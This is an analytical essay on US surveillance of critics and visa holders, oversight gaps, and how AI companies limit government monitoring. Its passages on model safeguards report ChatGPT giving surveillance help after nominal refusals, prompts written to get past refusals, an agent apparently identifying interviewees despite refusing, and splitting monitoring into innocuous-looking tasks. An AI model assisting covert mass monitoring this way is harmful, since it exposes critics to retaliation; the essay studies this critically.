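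In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore Section 702 of FISA. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican senator Mike Rounds wants to attach it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, also wants a quick renewal, because he expects the next Congress to insist on "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill. The latest account, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that the dispute was still unsettled in mid-November.

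Letting the law expire wouldn't necessarily reduce surveillance. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Executive Order 12333 already governs much of the NSA's collection abroad, without court review. Under it, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*.

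### Late discovery and flexible words

Official overseers found only one of these problems themselves.

| Programme or tool | Started | Came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | Burglary |
| Army files | Mid-1960s | 1970 | Former officer's article |
| NSA telephone records | 2001 | 2013 | Snowden's leak, after unconfirmed press reports in 2006 |
| FBI filter | 2014 | 2024 | Justice Department review |
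| Portland reports | July 2020 | July 2020 | Leak to a newspaper |

The list can't include programmes that nobody has discovered, so the typical delay may be longer. It also leaves out routine violations, which auditors find regularly. But it suggests that overseers are better at checking whether staff follow known procedures than at noticing a programme or tool nobody has told them about.

Agencies also defined terms in ways that kept their activities outside the rules. They called an entire country's phone records "relevant" and Americans' emails "incidental", and said that picking an American out of a list wasn't a "query". The term "mass domestic surveillance" raises the same problem. The Pentagon's chief technology officer says that law and policy already forbid such surveillance, but Just Security points out that the government doesn't apply the term to data it buys from brokers or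 to foreign intelligence programmes that collect Americans' messages.

Programmes also took on new purposes. Section 702 began as a tool against terrorism and other foreign threats. The NSA now also searches the data for people applying to travel to the United States, at first for links to terrorism and since 2024 for links to the drug trade. The State Department and DHS decide whether to admit anyone it flags, so a private message can now affect a visa much as a public post can. Just Security warns that the government has labelled alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and some Palestinian charities as terrorist organisations, which could justify using foreign intelligence powers against Americans in contact with them.

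### When oversight worked

Section 702's limits on surveillance of Americans offer less protection once messages are in a database than they do at collection, as the improper searches for protesters and donors show. At collection, the government can't target Americans or gather messages it knows to be entirely domestic. For that reason, PCLOB's members agreed unanimously in 2014 that Section 702 would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", and its defenders argue that it can't become another COINTELPRO.

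Courts and Congress have also forced changes. The NSA used to collect messages that mentioned a target, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. In 2016 it told the FISA court that analysts had broken the rules for searching this material. The court withheld its yearly approval while it looked into the problem. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting these messages, and Congress banned the practice in 2024. In February 2025, the court refused to approve surveillance of the drug trade until the NSA and CIA added a stricter standard for Americans' information to their rules. It approved the amended version in April.

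The NSA's bulk collection of phone records ended in 2015. That May, a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised it, and the section the government relied on was due to expire within weeks. Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one, which the NSA later shut down after receiving records it had no right to.

In these cases, the agency needed a court's annual approval or a vote in Congress by a certain date, and the court or Congress knew enough to ask for changes in return. The FBI needed no outside permission for COINTELPRO, and DHS needed none to write about journalists' tweets. ICE's monitoring of public posts is more like those two programmes than like Section 702, because no judge has to approve it every year.

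Oversight can also make staff too cautious. FBI employees told the Justice Department's inspector general that "audit fatigue" made some colleagues avoid searching Section 702 data. Staff at the DHS intelligence office saw threats online before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 but issued no warning, and the DHS inspector general found that criticism after Portland the previous summer had made some of them hesitate. Supporters of a warrant requirement reply that agents would have less to fear if a judge decided whether to allow a search. A federal court has since ruled that some FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about an American were unconstitutional because the FBI had no warrant, but Congress has not adopted a general warrant requirement.

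### Fewer watchdogs

The bodies that investigated many of these failures have become weaker. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which left only Beth Williams, too few for a formal vote. PCLOB's staff still published the April 2026 report on Section 702, which disclosed the rise in sensitive searches. But they published it without a board vote, and it relies heavily on briefings and correspondence from the agencies under review. A board with members from both parties could have recorded a dissent, as PCLOB did in 2014.

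In March 2025, DHS moved to cut nearly all the jobs in its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which had about 150 staff and investigated complaints against ICE and other parts of the department. A spokesperson accused the office and two other oversight offices of obstructing immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, DHS said it would keep the office, as the law requires, but with far fewer people. In January, the president had dismissed about 17 inspectors general, though not those at DHS or the Justice Department.

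These cuts came while DHS was expanding its checks on visa applicants and immigrants, and ICE was expanding its monitoring of critics. On 5 June 2026, the administration also withdrew President Biden's safeguards for national security uses of AI. Its replacement memorandum says these uses must respect civil liberties and the law, but it doesn't explain how agencies should ensure this.

### When a model does the searching

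*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, which Just Security published in July 2026, argues that language models could make several of the remaining rules ineffective. The rules for finding an American's messages are the clearest example. An agent has to enter something like a name or email address, and the system records it, which is how the Justice Department knows what to audit. A model can search by meaning instead, so an agent could ask who is organising a protest and find an American who never used the word "protest", without entering that person's name.

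If an agent asks a model that question about 100,000 stored messages and the model names 400 Americans, the number of searches for Americans in the annual statistics might not change. The phone records programme had a similar problem, since fewer than 300 search terms could lead to millions of people. The FBI's filter shows how long such a gap in the statistics can last.

Every search of Section 702 data, whether or not it names an American, must be designed to find foreign intelligence without bringing up other material unnecessarily. A general question about protest organisers would probably break that rule. But the requirements to approve, count and audit every search apply only when somebody recognises that the search concerns an American. Without those checks, the violation would be much harder to notice.

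Models could also get around the rule that hides Americans' names in NSA reports. The reports usually replace a name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person", and officials at other agencies must ask the NSA to reveal it. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024, mainly because of one report on foreign hackers. Each request leaves a record, but there may be no record if a model works out the name from the rest of the report, much as AI agents identified some of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews.

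Another rule requires agencies to delete most unreviewed messages after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that there is a reason to keep them. Analysts used to write those reasons themselves, which took time. A model could draft thousands a day, and an official would be unlikely to read them all before signing. Just Security considers the danger greatest for data collected under Executive Order 12333, because the agencies write and enforce those rules themselves.

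All this is a forecast. No public document shows that an agency has used a language model to avoid these rules, and any analysis by the FISA court is classified. But the weakness already exists, because the rules regulate individual searches and a model can examine everyone's messages in response to one question.

Automation could also make oversight easier. When an analyst reads a file, there may be no record of what the analyst was looking for. A model needs an instruction, and a system can store that instruction with the messages the model read and the answer it gave. An instruction to list people who criticise ICE would be hard to explain away. If the FBI's filter had kept such records, the Justice Department could have counted the searches and checked whether any were improper. Auditors could use a model to review millions of entries instead of relying on samples.

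The agency would first have to build such a system and let outsiders inspect it. A government study concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce near-real-time monitoring of searches within a year. Tamper-evident logs would make it harder to alter the records, but an official could still run an open-weight model on a computer that keeps no logs. Even complete records can only show whether staff followed the rules. If the rules allow officials to search for "hostile attitudes" towards American culture, an auditor could check every instruction and find no violation.

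## Technical limits on collection, identification and search

Some technical measures can limit monitoring against an agency's wishes. A platform can refuse to supply posts in bulk, and a writer can leave out identifying details. But after collection, the agency itself usually builds and runs any controls on searching the posts.

### Platform bans on surveillance

In 2016, the Chicago company Geofeedia was selling police a tool for monitoring social media. Fortune (2016) reported that an ACLU investigation had found police using data from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram to track protesters in Ferguson, Missouri, and in Baltimore. Instagram's programming interface gave Geofeedia public photos, with locations if users had tagged them, and Twitter gave it a searchable database of public tweets. Facebook and Instagram ended Geofeedia's access on 19 September, according to Anchorage Daily News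 (2016), while Twitter tried contractual limits before ending its access too.

Twitter then assured the public that using its data to track protesters was "absolutely unacceptable and prohibited", as The Intercept (2020) recounts. The company is now called X, and its *Restricted use cases* still forbids customers to use its data for surveillance, for monitoring protests or for inferring anyone's political beliefs or union membership. They may analyse posts in aggregate if they store no personal data. Customers must also declare what they want the data for, and X's *Developer Policy* makes that declaration binding. A customer who starts using posts for a new purpose without approval can lose access.

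If X enforced these rules, its customers could do hardly any political monitoring with its data. But Dataminr, an official X partner that buys access to every post, alerted Los Angeles police to more than 50 protests between October 2023 and April 2024. At least a dozen of the alerts came before the protest, according to emails obtained by The Intercept (2025). A Dataminr employee also wrote to officers about a planned protest that the company's software had apparently missed. The emails don't show whether police acted on the alerts. Dataminr has long argued that it only passes on public news, but neither company has explained how the alerts comply with X's ban on monitoring protests. X also has a financial reason not to enforce the ban, because it could lose a large customer.

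Other monitoring companies, including Babel Street and ShadowDragon, have advertised access to data from X or Meta. Snow and Dyson (2023), in *The Federal Trade Commission Must Investigate Meta and X*, argued that tools this large probably need special access from the platforms, and called for audits of how customers use the data. Their inference about special access is reasonable but not certain, because companies can collect posts on a large scale without permission.

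### Rate limits and lawsuits against scrapers

A rate limit caps how many posts one account or internet address can load in a given time. If a platform allowed 10,000 posts per account per day, a monitor would need 50,000 accounts to read 500 million posts in a day, but only one account to read a critic's last 500. Rate limits therefore obstruct mass monitoring much more than targeted monitoring, though they also hinder archivists and academic researchers. Lermen and colleagues recommend rate limits, along with detecting scrapers and restricting bulk exports, but say only that these steps may make deanonymisation less severe.

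Scrapers get around rate limits by creating more accounts. Meta alleged that Voyager Labs, which sells analysis to police, had used 38,000 fake Facebook accounts to scrape data from more than 600,000 people, according to MediaPost's *Analytics Company Voyager Labs Settles Scraping Battle With Meta*. Meta sued in January 2023, and in December 2024 Voyager agreed to stop scraping Facebook and Instagram and to delete the data. Voyager also paid Meta, according to a later update to Romero's *Leading the Fight Against Scraping-for-Hire* (2023).

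LinkedIn won similar terms from two software companies, ProAPIs and Netswift, in September 2026. Its complaint described how hard it is to stop scraping by technical means alone, according to *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* (Smalley, 2026). LinkedIn usually blocked the fake accounts within hours, but by then they could have copied hundreds of profiles, and the companies allegedly created hundreds or thousands of new accounts every day. If 1,000 accounts a day each copied 200 profiles, they would collect 200,000 profiles a day. ProAPIs says it doesn't offer tools to scrape LinkedIn.

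Platforms have a weaker case against scrapers that never log in. A federal judge ruled that the data company Bright Data hadn't broken Meta's terms of service, because it collected only public data while logged out. Meta then dropped the case, according to MediaPost's *Meta Abandons Lawsuit Against Bright Data Over Scraping*. Meta could put more posts behind a login, but that would also shut out readers without accounts. Scrapers can also copy posts from search results. In July 2026, a judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi, a company that does this, though Google may refile, according to Techdirt's *reddit* archive.

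Suing scrapers can also hurt people who study the platforms. X sued two nonprofits that had scraped tweets for research on hate speech, and appeal judges seemed sceptical of its claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. A court order against one scraper does not stop the others. 404 Media's *The 200+ Sites an ICE Surveillance Contractor is Monitoring* reports that ShadowDragon, an ICE contractor, draws on more than 200 sites and services. Each site or service would have to protect its own users.

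### Private accounts and encryption

Users can keep crawlers away from their posts by making their accounts private, but they then lose most of their audience. Any follower can still copy a post, and a fake account may get accepted as a follower. Visa applicants who must make their profiles public don't have this option. Making an account private later may not help, since the profiles ICE's contractors can compile may include deleted messages, according to Maxwell.

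End-to-end encryption protects private messages more strongly. The sender's device scrambles the message, and only the recipients' devices have the keys to unscramble it, so the company that carries the message can't read it or hand over its contents. Encryption doesn't protect public posts, which are meant for everyone to read, or stop a member of a group chat from passing messages to the police. It also prevents the company from seeing threats and abuse.

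Spyware can read encrypted messages on the phone itself, where they are unencrypted. ICE revived a contract for Graphite, which can reportedly get into WhatsApp and Signal (ScheerPost, 2025). In June 2026, Meta took new legal action against NSO Group, the maker of the spyware Pegasus, over an attempt to trick WhatsApp users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches new legal action against spyware manufacturer*). But an agency has to infect phones to use such a tool, which is much harder than feeding a million stored messages to a model. Encryption may therefore fail to protect a particular dissident but still make it impractical to read everyone's messages.

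### Separate accounts and posting less

People who want to speak in public can make themselves harder to identify by writing less, because deanonymisation works much better on people who have revealed more. However, this limits how much they can say.

A separate account for politics means giving up less speech, but it works only if the writer also leaves their job, home town and unusual hobbies out of it, and preferably uses a different email address and phone number. X says it wants people to feel comfortable having a pseudonymous identity. Its customers, unlike scrapers, have a contract with X that generally requires them to get a user's consent before linking an account to a person. The contract makes an exception for public information that the user would expect others to use in this way.

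A separate account may also fail to protect its owner if the platform is subpoenaed. In a handful of known cases, large platforms privately resisted ICE's attempts to identify people who had tracked immigration operations or criticised the government, according to Techdirt's *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back On ICE Subpoenas* (2026). Users can't count on a platform to resist.

### Rewriting posts to remove clues

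Older anonymisation software finds explicit identifiers, such as names and addresses, and blacks them out. It often misses clues that depend on context, as *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) points out. Newer methods use one model as an attacker and another as an editor. The attacker guesses details such as the writer's age and location, and identifies the words that led to each guess. The editor rewrites those words. For example, it might change a commuter's complaint about a "hook turn" to one about waiting at a junction. The two models repeat the process until the attacker finds nothing more or they reach a set number of rounds.

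In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) compared several methods of editing text, including their own, also called GRASP, on 723 synthetic comments and 500 harder texts with subtler clues about the writer. A stronger model, GLM-5, then tried to infer eight of the writer's attributes from each edited text and scored how much of the original meaning had survived, from 0 to 1. The table gives GRASP's results at its most private setting.

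| Method | Ordinary texts: correct guesses | Ordinary texts: meaning kept | Hard texts: correct guesses | Hard texts: meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 62% | 1.00 | 78% | 1.00 |
| Redaction (Microsoft Azure) | 61% | 0.94 | 73% | 0.90 |
| Rewriting with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 0.75 | 47% | 0.72 |
| Rewriting with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 | 45% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, most private setting | 20% | 0.42 | 33% | 0.36 |

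Redaction barely helped, but GRASP cut the attacker's success on hard texts by more than half. The resulting text still read smoothly but, according to GLM-5, had lost most of its meaning. On the hard texts, the share of correct guesses fell from 89% to 21% for location but only from 91% to 53% for age, and it hardly changed for income.

These figures probably overstate the protection for someone with a long posting history, since each text was tested separately. If every post had an independent 21% chance of revealing the writer's location, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of ten posts revealed it. The test also covered only guesses about attributes, not attempts to name the writers. Political views weren't among the eight attributes, and hiding them would defeat the purpose of a political post, so a classifier can still flag an anonymised complaint about ICE.

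Attackers may also use stronger models after a post is online, so testing it against today's models does not guarantee that it will stay safe. In one version of their training, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded the editor only for making a particular attacker guess wrong. The editor learned to disguise clues instead of removing them, and GLM-5, a stronger model, still guessed correctly from many of the disguised clues.

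Some of the loss of meaning may be avoidable. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) argues that most anonymization methods ignore why a writer included a personal detail. A nurse who complains about staffing at her hospital needs readers to know that she is a nurse, but not that she has twins. An editing tool that made this distinction could remove the mention of her twins and keep her job, though her job would still narrow the search for her.

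A writer who uses a large online model has to send the original text to a company. A small model on the writer's own computer avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting with small models can make a text useless. GRASP does run on a small model, but each full round takes about 14 seconds. Five rounds take over a minute per post, which few people would put up with for every comment.

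### Whether speakers should have to protect themselves

All these precautions leave the work to the person speaking. Krištopaitytė reported that ICE's own advice to people who don't want it to collect their posts includes not posting. In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026) objects that nobody should have to choose between speaking freely and protecting their immigration status. Femia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that brought the case for three unions.

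The objection is convincing about who should be responsible. Someone who removes most of the meaning from a post to stay safe has already lost much of what free speech is supposed to protect. The burden is also unequal, because noncitizens have the most to lose and some have to hand over their account names anyway. The availability of self-protection doesn't justify the monitoring, but it is still worth teaching because a frightened student can open a separate account immediately, while a lawsuit may take years.

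### Controls on searching collected posts

If the law allows an agency to read public posts to find threats against its buildings, the agency could design its system to do that and little else.

A monitoring agency could delete every unflagged post within a day, so nobody could later search the same collection for critics. But deleting them all would prevent the agency from finding out which threats its model missed. Keeping a random sample of one post in 10,000 for testing would solve most of that problem. Flagged posts would remain, including any false alarms that reviewers didn't delete.

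Some kinds of social media monitoring require less personal data than others. The DHS Privacy Office's *DHS Social Media Update* (2016) describes "situational awareness" as passive observation that collects minimal personal information. But it states that most of the department's social media collection was for operational uses, such as screening individuals, which require information about particular people.

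The system could also accept only approved instructions. An officer would enter a case number and choose "threats of violence against this building", but couldn't type "find people who criticise the director". Someone outside the officer's team would have to approve any new instruction. This would slow urgent work, so the system might need an emergency option with a review afterwards. These limits also wouldn't stop an officer from entering a false case number, or a manager from approving a vague instruction. And officers can bypass them by using other people's systems. ScheerPost describes how informal sharing by local police let ICE reach systems it wasn't authorised to use.

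For some purposes, officials don't need to see posts. A health department tracking overdoses could receive only the number of people who mention them in each county. But totals can still expose individuals. If a count of critics in a university department is 40 with one researcher included and 39 without her, anyone who sees both totals knows that she is a critic.

Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each total. In a standard version, the noise changes a count by two people on average. Any published result is then at most 1.65 times as likely if the researcher is in the count as if she isn't, so it reveals little about her. An error of two matters little in a county total of 4,000 cases. But repeated reports about the same people weaken the protection, because the noise averages out. Totals also can't be used to find the person who made a threat, and they protect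 nobody if officials can read the underlying posts.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A log of searches can help an outside inspector discover whether staff followed these rules, provided the agency can't quietly edit it. Each entry should record the time, the officer, the stated purpose, the model, the exact instruction and the posts it returned. The software then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

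hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is the function that calculates the fingerprint, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Suppose an officer asks the model on Monday for a list of the director's critics, and on Friday a manager changes the entry for that request to "bomb threats". Monday's fingerprint no longer matches the entry, and recalculating that fingerprint would make every later one wrong.

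The manager could recalculate the whole chain after changing an entry, so the agency has to send its latest fingerprint regularly to somebody outside, such as a court. If it does this every hour, the manager can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. The court learns nothing about the searches from the fingerprint. An inspector with access to the full log can later recalculate the chain and compare the result with the court's copy. A variant called a Merkle tree arranges the fingerprints in branches, so the inspector can check one entry among a million using only about 20 fingerprints.

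A search log like this misses any search run on another computer and can't show whether an entry was true when the officer typed it. Unless someone independent reads the entries, the log won't stop an officer from searching for critics every day, even if it records every search.

ICE has assigned at least some of this checking to itself. In a privacy assessment of ICE's case management system, DHS (2016) let the agency's Office of Professional Responsibility audit the system for misuse. Wilkins reports that the same office also monitors posts about ICE. The assessment is ten years old and doesn't cover the social media tools, but if the office audited those too, it would be checking its own searches for ICE's critics. An inspector general or a court would be a better reviewer, if it had the staff and the authority to demand explanations.

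### When the agency wants to misuse the system

Built-in controls depend on the people in charge wanting to follow the rules. They work best against a careless analyst or an officer looking up a former partner. If senior officials want a list of critics, they can approve the instruction, extend the deletion deadline and ignore the audit.

The controls are stronger when the agency can't change them alone. For instance, the system could run new instructions only with a court's digital signature. Officials could still order engineers to remove that check, but more people would have to take part, and one of them might object or keep evidence. The check would also protect public posts less well than private messages, because an agency can't easily get private messages from another source. An official whose own system blocks a search for critics can have a contractor collect the same public posts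 again and label a day's worth for about $11,000.

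## Limits set by AI companies

An official or contractor who wants a day's posts labelled for $11,000 usually has to buy the labelling from a supplier. A company that sells access to a language model can limit monitoring by forbidding it in the terms of use, training the model to refuse requests for it, and finding customers who do it anyway and closing their accounts.

### Terms of use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bans many uses of them in its *Usage Policy*. Customers may not track people without their consent by monitoring their "online activities, communications, or associations", even if they only analyse existing data. They also may not unmask pseudonymous writers in order to harass or surveil them, infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, or pick out content for a government to censor. ICE's May 2025 work statement describes tracking the emotions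 and topics of the agency's critics for months. A contractor who used Claude for this work would break at least two of Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic's customers may moderate content and analyse posts in aggregate, as long as this doesn't serve a banned purpose. The company may also agree different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate, so readers can't tell from the public policy what a particular agency may do. The Decoder, citing Semafor, reports that Anthropic refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. Two senior officials worried that the company's motives were political and that the vague wording of its ban on "domestic surveillance" let it choose whom to refuse.

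OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". Public posts may not count as private information, but another clause bans classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. Any national security or intelligence use needs OpenAI's approval. Google's policy for its generative AI products, as revised in December 2024, bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Two months later, Google dropped an older promise not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms.

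### How often ChatGPT helps when asked

Terms of use don't restrain customers who ignore them, but a model can still refuse those customers' requests. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested how often ChatGPT refuses by entering 55 plain-language surveillance requests on its public website between March and May 2026. The requests covered subjects such as camera networks, finding individuals, writing monitoring software and censorship. The researchers read every answer themselves and found substantive guidance in 33 (60%). When asked for the specifications of a hidden audio network in an apartment, ChatGPT described such a network.

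In some answers, ChatGPT declined the request, then supplied working code or detailed instructions with a brief ethical caveat. Anyone who counted every apology as a refusal would have overestimated how safe the model was.

ChatGPT's 60% rate of helping applies only to the requests tested, not to surveillance requests in general. The prompts weren't a representative sample, and Hussain and Vincent adjusted them after a pilot to bring out a wide range of answers. They point out that the number of possible requests is practically unlimited, so no test could cover them all. Some of their requests could come from people with innocent aims, such as someone building a facial recognition system with several cameras. Of a second set of 55 requests, written to get past refusals, 40 succeeded. Those requests concerned different tasks, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how much the wording helped.

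SocialHarmBench, a larger test that Hussain and Vincent describe, has 585 prompts covering 34 countries and seven sociopolitical subjects, including surveillance. It uses automated classifiers to score answers from both open-weight and consumer models. It leaves out any request that could plausibly be innocent, which makes the results easier to interpret because a model that helps with an openly repressive request has clearly failed. But this also excludes much of what a monitoring agency would ask for, since most of those requests look innocent.

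### Why the controls leak

A prompt containing one post and a question about it may not show who is asking or why. ICE wanted its contractor to rate posts about the agency as positive, neutral or negative. A drinks company tracking its reputation makes the same request with a different name. A model that refused such requests would be useless for market research, content moderation and most academic work on online speech. The opioid study, for example, relied on commercial models to label thousands of tweets.

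An agency can also split a monitoring programme into tasks that are harmless on their own, such as translating posts, summarising long documents and checking whether two records describe the same person. Ordinary customers use language models for the same tasks. The agency can buy each task from a different supplier, and only its own software needs to combine the results.

Refusals work better when the purpose of a request is clear. Lermen and colleagues told an agent to identify scientists from interviews the scientists had given. The agent refused or gave up in most cases, but it still apparently identified nine people.

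An AI company should catch more mass monitoring by examining accounts than by relying on refusals, because it can look at all of a customer's requests together. It would easily notice half a billion requests a day containing the same question about ICE. But a social network that moderates its users' posts might send just as many, so the company would also need to know who the customer is and what happens to the labels. Closer checks would themselves be a form of monitoring, because AI companies would read more of what their other customers write.

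An AI company may see very little of how its models are used on a classified network. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI accepts that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments.

Almost none of these limits apply to open-weight models, which include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A licence may forbid surveillance, but the developer can't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy, has no account to close and can't strengthen the refusals in copies that people already have. OpenAI learned of Qianyue, the Chinese monitoring tool built mainly around an open-weight model, only because people working on it also used ChatGPT.

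The controls are weakest for labelling, because small downloadable models can do much of it. They probably matter more for tasks that need the best hosted models, which may include identifying the author of a single anonymous text. The controls also produce evidence, and much of what the public knows about Chinese monitoring tools comes from accounts that OpenAI investigated and banned.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

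A company has more influence when a government wants to run the company's best model on government networks, because the two must negotiate a contract. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language.

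Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but argued that some mass surveillance of Americans was legal only because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei added that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two bans had never delayed the military's use of Claude.

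According to Amodei, the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove the bans under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He called these threats contradictory because the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential.

Despite Anthropic's fears, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

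Officials also worried that Anthropic might cut them off mid-operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

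By 28 February, President Trump had ordered the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. It also ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

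### OpenAI's agreement and the meaning of "mass domestic surveillance"

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The next day it published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They allow the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" but forbid unconstrained monitoring of Americans' "private information". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, noted that this phrase didn't rule out the use of personal data bought from brokers. After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause on 2 March that explicitly mentions purchased data.

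| Terms | Surveillance they forbid | Purchased data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract | "mass surveillance of Americans" | Covered, judging by Amodei's statement |
| The department's demand | Whatever the law forbids | Allowed as long as buying it is lawful |
| OpenAI's first version | "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Apparently not covered |
| OpenAI's amended version | "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals" | Covered |

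Everyone involved said they opposed mass domestic surveillance, but they disagreed about what the term includes. Suppose the department buys location records for a million American phones and asks a model which owners attended a protest. The government doesn't count such purchases as surveillance, because a company collected the data and sold it lawfully. Amodei objects to the analysis, whoever collected the data. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly argued in Fortune (2026) that an agency that lets AI analyse massive amounts of purchased data may "in effect" be engaging in mass surveillance.

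This disagreement helps explain why the department wouldn't simply accept a ban on something it considered illegal. A ban on only what the law already forbids would have changed little for the department, but one that covered purchased data would have made it give up something the law allows and given Anthropic a say in the limits.

OpenAI's amended clause seems to forbid the search for protesters, but it is weakened by the word "deliberate" and by a companion sentence that forbids only "intentional" domestic surveillance. Tech Policy Press warned that these words could "dramatically undercut" the clause by leaving out Americans whose information is part of a larger dataset. An analyst looking for foreign propaganda might have a model read millions of posts, many by Americans, and call the Americans' posts incidental, as intelligence agencies already do with Americans' emails collected under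 Section 702.

OpenAI's first version probably didn't protect public posts, which are hardly "private information". The amended version bans "monitoring" in general, which seems broad enough to include public posts, but the extracts don't mention them. Neither version protects foreign students, because "U.S. persons" normally means citizens and permanent residents. OpenAI's own principles are broader, rejecting mass surveillance of anyone within a government's jurisdiction and any use of AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. But they describe the banned monitoring as "unauthorized or unconstrained", so they may allow monitoring that a law authorises.

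OpenAI argues that it can enforce its limits better than Anthropic could. The department can use the models only through the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs, including classifiers that check for banned uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances are also involved, and the company can end the contract if the department breaks it. OpenAI is "confident" that mass surveillance of Americans "cannot happen". This seems overconfident, since its classifiers would have to distinguish domestic monitoring from foreign intelligence work that involves very similar requests. The Intercept (2026) also found that OpenAI's confusing statements about the deal raised more questions about how far it would cooperate with the government.

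The Defense Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The existing agreement covers only the Defense Department, so it doesn't restrict ICE or the State Department, which have done most of the known monitoring of critics and visa holders.

In May, the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". According to Just Security, AI companies other than Anthropic have mostly accepted the government's view that existing law is enough.

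### Two courts, two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 27 August, she struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

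The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April, it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military technology during an armed conflict. On 25 September, it upheld the designation two to one.

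The majority's reasoning matters to any supplier that restricts how a government may use its model. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can do this without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's quotation of the opinion. Anthropic replied that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever.

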